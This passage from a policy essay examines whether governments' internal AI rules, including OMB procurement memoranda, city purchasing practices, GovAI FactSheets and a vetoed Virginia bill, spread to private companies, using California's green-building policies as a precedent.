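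The usual reply is that a company's decision can do just as much damage. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) lists decisions about jobs, credit and interest rates alongside those about pensions, housing assistance and unemployment benefits. He adds that many small decisions can add up to a large effect, for example if software consistently charges some groups higher prices. Losing a job offer because of a company's software may harm someone far more than a delay in getting a government permit.

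Being able to go elsewhere can also protect people less than it seems to. If five insurers in a region buy the same risk model and it wrongly marks a driver as a likely fraudster, she can apply to all five and get the same answer. None of them has the state's power to take her money, but competition hasn't given her a real alternative.

The state's coercive power justifies some extra duties, such as proving a debt before collecting it, but it doesn't justify exempting companies from testing their software or telling people about it. Companies' power over jobs and credit doesn't mean they need the same rules as governments, since companies can't arrest people. Zuiderveen Borgesius favours separate rules for each sector because different values are at stake.

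A reasonable standard would depend on how badly a mistake could hurt someone, whether that person could go elsewhere, and whether the organisation could enforce its decision on its own. Police and benefits agencies would have the strictest rules, followed by lenders, insurers and large employers, while a shop that recommends shoes would need very few. The EU comes closest by requiring rights assessments from lenders and some insurers as well as public bodies, but it doesn't require them from large private employers, and it hides police systems from the public.

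## Whether internal rules spread outward

If companies adopted the safeguards that governments apply to their own departments, the gap between the two sets of rules would matter less. The safeguards could spread to companies in three ways, and each would leave different evidence.

A benefits agency might require its fraud-flagging software to let investigators override any score and record their reasons. The supplier might then add this feature to the version it sells to banks, because maintaining one product costs less than maintaining two. To confirm that the agency's demand caused the change, a researcher would have to show that the banks' version changed afterward and that rival products without government customers did not change in the same way.

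Legislators might instead copy the agency's rule into a law for companies. Matching wording is evidence of copying, especially if it is unusual, but both texts could also have drawn on an older one. A drafter's notes or testimony would be better evidence.

A bank might also adopt the agency's practice voluntarily. Showing this would require evidence that the bank acted after the agency did, that no law or contract required it to, and that the agency's example influenced it, since the bank may have had the same idea independently.

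### Green buildings in California

The best-measured precedent for internal rules spreading through government purchasing comes from construction. In the 2000s, some California cities required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard but did not require private developers to do the same. Most of these policies specified LEED, a certification that the non-profit US Green Building Council started in 1998. A building earns points for features ranging from bicycle racks to the clean-up of a polluted site. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examined whether the policies led private developers to seek LEED certification too.

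Cities with policies were larger, richer and greener to begin with, so simply comparing them with cities without policies would mislead. Simcoe and Toffel therefore sorted cities into ten bands by population and six by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a hybrid popular with environmentally minded drivers. They compared each city that had a policy only with cities without one in the same population and Prius bands. By 2008, 40 Californian cities had some green building policy. The researchers left out the four largest, which had no counterparts, seven that also regulated private builders, and three others without a match. That left 26 cities with policies and 180 without. The two groups also had similar incomes, education levels and numbers of solar installations, although the researchers had not matched on those.

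For each year a city's policy was in place, private developers there registered about 2.1 more buildings for LEED than developers in the matched cities. That is a large difference, since the average city in the comparison had only 7.4 private registrations in total from 2001 to 2008. Cities with policies also gained about nine more LEED-accredited architects, engineers and other professionals a year, though this estimate is less certain.

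Simcoe and Toffel also looked at 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city that did. Developers there registered 0.15 more buildings a year than in matched cities, against an average total of 1.3. This helps rule out favouritism as the explanation. A council that builds green might also approve green private projects faster, but a neighbouring council without a policy has less reason to.

The before-and-after evidence is weaker. In the 26 cities, private registrations grew faster after the policies began, but the increase was too uncertain to rule out chance. In the neighbouring cities, the increase was statistically significant, but professionals there had begun to seek accreditation faster before the policies took effect, perhaps because they had followed the public debate.

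Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock. Architects were reluctant to train in LEED without demand from developers, who were reluctant to plan green buildings until they could find trained architects. A city that committed to LEED gave architects guaranteed work. Two other explanations fit the data less well. If the policies had mainly made people aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in cities with greener residents. If they had mainly lowered suppliers' prices, they should have had more effect in small cities with little competition. The researchers found neither pattern.

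Simcoe and Toffel also explain why construction was a favourable case. Federal, state and local government accounted for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, so its demand mattered to suppliers. Developers had their own reason to follow, because LEED buildings rented for 3% to 5% more, while the extra design and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project. LEED was also just becoming the dominant standard. Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting the same result where government buys little, private buyers gain little or the technology is already mature.

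AI meets these conditions only in part. A bank benefits from accurate fraud software, but it gains much less from an appeals process for people the software wrongly flags. AI also lacks a close equivalent of LEED. Companies can be certified under ISO 42001, an international standard, but it covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular product works well. Government probably has the most buying power over products with few private customers, such as parole scores and benefit systems. An agency buying hiring tools or chatbots is one customer among many.

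### What federal agencies ask of AI suppliers

The main federal purchasing rules are in OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, which OMB issued on the same day as M-25-21. They apply to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts from that date. Where relevant, a contract has to:

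- require compliance with the minimum practices if the AI is high-impact
- let the agency monitor and test the system regularly, using test data that the supplier can't see
- describe how the supplier tests the system
- bar the supplier from training commercial models on the agency's non-public data without its consent
- make it practical to switch suppliers, for example by making data and models portable

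Some of these terms could easily benefit private buyers. Once a supplier has written down how it tests its fraud model, it can send the same document to a bank with little extra work. A data export tool also works for every customer. Other terms help only the agency. A supplier that lets federal staff test its software on their own data does not have to offer the bank the same access.

Purchasing can also spread only the safeguards that are built into the product. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, give the example of a clause requiring that an official can override every AI recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. A supplier could include these features in the software it sells to everyone, but it can't supply a bank with staff who have time to reconsider a decision.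 Abbasi and colleagues argue that public buyers rarely write such requirements into tenders and leave the design to suppliers. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

M-25-22 excludes common commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. In deciding what qualifies, an agency considers whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses besides AI. The exclusion saves agencies a lot of paperwork, but it also leaves out many of the products through which a change made for government would reach the most private users.

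In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. That December, OMB's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, set out how agencies should write this into contracts. They must ask suppliers for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides and a way for users to report biased answers. They can also ask for the results of bias tests and the standing instructions a developer gives its model. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

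Training a separate model for government is expensive, so a developer has a reason to change its model for everyone. But it can meet much of M-26-04 more cheaply by giving government users different instructions or filters, while private customers keep the ordinary version. The memorandum also expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, which gives suppliers less reason to redesign their products. Purchasing can spread contested rules as easily as safeguards, so if suppliers did redesign their products, one administration's idea of neutrality could shape the answers private users get, without a vote in Congress.

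Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, doubts that M-26-04 will do much even within government. She objects that OMB sets no minimum level of detail for model cards and relies on suppliers' own test results. Her example is xAI's Grok, which federal agencies use. The model card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". The objection about detail is strong, because a supplier can comply with a vague document. The objection about testing is weaker, since M-25-22 still requires agencies to test products themselves as far as practicable.

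### Free trials, small purchases and standard terms

Contract terms have an effect only if somebody negotiates a contract. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves, so they depended on suppliers.

In a formal purchase, a city publishes its requirements, staff score the proposals, and lawyers negotiate a contract. The city can ask about accuracy or bias at each step. Three of the seven cities had changed their procedures for AI, for instance by adding questions for suppliers or a separate review by IT staff.

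But cities often acquire AI in other ways. Most let employees use a government payment card for purchases below a set amount. City officials designed these thresholds on the assumption that cheap purchases carry little risk. That assumption is more reasonable for stationery than for AI, because a free transcription tool can expose residents' private information just as an expensive one can. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. An IT director elsewhere said his department often couldn't see what other departments had bought until afterwards.

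A city that takes a free trial or makes a small purchase usually accepts the supplier's standard terms. The supplier never receives the city's questions, so it has no reason to change anything for that city, let alone for private customers. The same happens when a city joins a contract that another government negotiated. Suppliers also add AI features to software that a city already uses, and staff have struggled to turn some of them off. One city stopped paying for the video service Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

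Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal process. Their interviews show how this happens, but the researchers did not count purchases, so they can't establish that it is true of most of them. The sample also leaned towards large cities, which probably have more bargaining power than small ones.

Even in formal purchases, suppliers often withheld accuracy figures for different demographic groups and would not say whether they would train their models on city data. Because her city required an AI review before any purchase, one IT director was able to reject a supplier that called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities the reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, and it went ahead.

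Federal agencies have more formal rules, but some have bought AI for $1 or less. Hickok reports that OpenAI agreed to supply the government for $1 until August 2026, and that xAI signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 for $0.42 per agency. An agency that threatens to end such a deal puts almost none of the supplier's revenue at risk. The agency still has some influence, since suppliers presumably offer these prices to get officials used to their products. Both deals were made before M-25-22's terms became compulsory, so agencies did not have to include those terms until they extended or replaced the contracts.

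### What suppliers disclose

Many cities now ask suppliers to fill in the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote the form and publishes many of the answers. A bank or employer can read those answers, so a government requirement could plausibly help private buyers as well.

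In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reader would learn from 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers scored them on a three-point scale and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people who worked for suppliers and ten who worked for public bodies.

Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 earned the top score. Twenty-two earned the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a figure. No supplier reported results on a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

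Suppliers gave understandable reasons. Several saw the form as a chance to advertise. Some feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records laws. Others had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data that company had used. Agencies are likely to have the same problem under M-26-04, because they often buy models through resellers, which OMB accepts may have less information to give.

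Kuehnert and colleagues worked closely with the coalition but advise it not to certify products based on the FactSheets alone. They consider the form more useful for starting a conversation. That seems right for a city that can follow up with questions, but it does little to help a private employer who only finds the form online.

### Tracing the words of a Virginia bill

Virginia legislators may have copied the phrase "principal basis" from OMB, which used it in M-24-10 in March 2024. Ten months later it appeared in a bill on companies' AI, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), or HB 2094. The version legislators passed kept the "principal basis" test, according to Saul Ewing's *Virginia Passes Second Of Its Kind AI Anti-Discrimination Statute*. M-25-21 can't be the source, because OMB issued it ten days after the governor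 vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025 (Levi and Ridgway, 2025, *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions*).

But the two texts use the phrase differently. A committee draft of HB 2094 from January 2025 defines "principal basis" as using an AI output to make a decision without human review or without meaningful consideration by a human. A lender whose staff properly considered each score could therefore have avoided the bill's requirements. M-25-21 doesn't exempt a system just because a human oversees it.

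Other parts of the draft have much clearer ancestors.

| Wording in the Virginia draft | Closest earlier text | Likely relationship |
|---|---|---|
| **AI "infers from the inputs such system receives how to generate outputs"** | The OECD's definition of AI, which the EU and Colorado also adapted | Shared source |
| **Exceptions for a "narrow procedural task", a "preparatory task" and two other kinds** | The same four exceptions in the EU's AI Act | Copied, perhaps through another state's bill |
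| **Three-part definition of a "substantial factor"** | Colorado's 2024 Act | Copied, then narrowed |
| **"Principal basis"** | M-24-10 | Possible but unproven |

The "substantial factor" row shows that Virginia's drafters started from Colorado's Act, a law for companies and other deployers, and narrowed it. In Colorado's Act, a factor was substantial if it assisted in making a decision, could alter the outcome and came from an AI system. The Virginia draft keeps the second and third conditions but replaces "assists in making" with "the principal basis for making", so it covers less.

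Virginia's drafters may have taken that phrase from OMB's memorandum, or they may have used ordinary legal English. Their definition of AI gives some reason to doubt that they worked from the memorandum, because it follows the OECD's, whereas OMB's comes from a 2018 defence act, as Friedler and Selbst explain. But a difference in wording doesn't rule out influence. OMB issued M-25-21 and M-25-22 on the same day, yet M-25-22 restates the definition of high-impact AI from M-25-21 with "a principal basis" changed to "the primary basis". Only a drafting record could settle where Virginia's phrase came from.

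Internal rules may even have made the bill easier to reject. When Governor Youngkin vetoed it, he pointed to the AI safeguards that Virginia's executive branch had already set up, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Simcoe and Toffel raise the similar possibility that private buyers lose interest in green products if they think government is already doing enough. Even after the veto, businesses with state contracts still had to meet the AI standards under the governor's 2024 order, according to Ogletree Deakins, another law firm.

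Clearer cases of copying are hard to find. Canada's bill for companies did not use the federal directive's four levels, and the EU extended its social-scoring ban to companies before any public authority had to comply with it.

### Legal rewards for following NIST

A legislature can also encourage companies to follow a government document without copying its text into law. Under the Virginia draft, a system that conformed to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* or ISO 42001 would have been presumed to meet the bill's related requirements. Colorado's 2024 Act, since repealed, offered a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework or an equivalent.

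The reward in Texas is in force but narrower. Suppose a landlord's internal review finds that a branch manager deliberately set the screening software to reject tenants of one nationality. Under HB 149, the landlord can escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's guide to managing generative AI or another recognised framework. This gives companies a reason to set up a review process but doesn't guarantee that the process is strict, because NIST doesn't limit how much risk they may accept.

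These rewards spread the use of NIST's framework, which is a government document but not an internal rule, because NIST wrote it for any organisation. The framework also influenced the federal memoranda, because President Biden ordered OMB in October 2023 to base its minimum practices partly on the framework and partly on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. A federal agency and a Texas landlord may take similar steps because both sets of rules draw on NIST's framework, even though neither set was copied from the other.

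The rewards in HB 149 also make voluntary adoption harder to identify. If the landlord starts testing its software, it may be following the government's example or seeking those rewards.

### Influence in the other direction

Outside influence on government rules is better documented than the influence of those rules on companies. M-24-10 drew on the *Blueprint*, which Friedler and Selbst trace to about ten years of work by civil society groups, industry and academics on AI principles and the harm AI can do. Friedler helped write the *Blueprint*, so she has an interest in stressing its influence, but Biden's order supports her account.

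Hickok claims some credit for her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy. It urged OMB for years to issue the guidance Congress had required, and proposed impact assessments before purchase, public registers and independent evaluation. OMB later adopted versions of some of these ideas. But other groups made similar proposals, so the resemblance doesn't show whose argument persuaded officials.

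Companies have contributed specific documents as well as general principles. In 2019, researchers mostly from Google published a proposal for the model card, a short summary of how a model performs and where it should not be used. IBM researchers proposed a similar "factsheet" for AI suppliers the same year. The GovAI Coalition based its own FactSheet on both, according to Kuehnert and colleagues. In M-26-04, OMB tells agencies to ask for model cards and similar summaries, along with the acceptable use policies that developers typically write already.

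OMB made its rule easy to meet by asking for documents that large developers already produced. This is practical, but it puts little pressure on those developers to do anything new. The coalition's form may have a greater effect on smaller suppliers, which had no such document until a city asked for one. Through government, these suppliers have adopted a practice that began in large companies.

### Gaps in the evidence

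None of these AI studies follows a product from the government market into the private one. Johnson and colleagues interviewed city staff but no private buyers. Kuehnert and colleagues scored what suppliers wrote but did not compare earlier and later versions of their products. Neither study can show whether a supplier improved its testing for all customers because a public body asked it to.

Simcoe and Toffel could measure spread because the Green Building Council keeps a public database of registered buildings, including private ones. Researchers have no comparable list of the AI systems that companies use. The EU's database will not provide one, because most private deployers will not have to register.

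Researchers could start with suppliers' own documents. They could pair hiring or fraud-detection products that have federal customers with similar products that don't, then compare manuals, test reports and release notes from before and after 30 September 2025. If M-25-22 affected the private market, the products with federal customers should have changed more, including in the versions sold to companies. Cities adopted the GovAI Coalition's contract terms at different times, so a study of those terms could use a design closer to the Californian one.

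Voluntary adoption would be harder to study because a researcher would have to ask companies when and why they began to keep an AI inventory or write impact assessments. Some would have done so to prepare for the EU's rules or to seek protection under Texas law, but they might say they were following the government's example because that sounds better.

Researchers would also need to check whether the safeguards worked. Simcoe and Toffel counted registered buildings but did not measure whether those buildings used less energy. A bank could adopt an agency's impact assessment form in full and still wrongly refuse as many customers as before.
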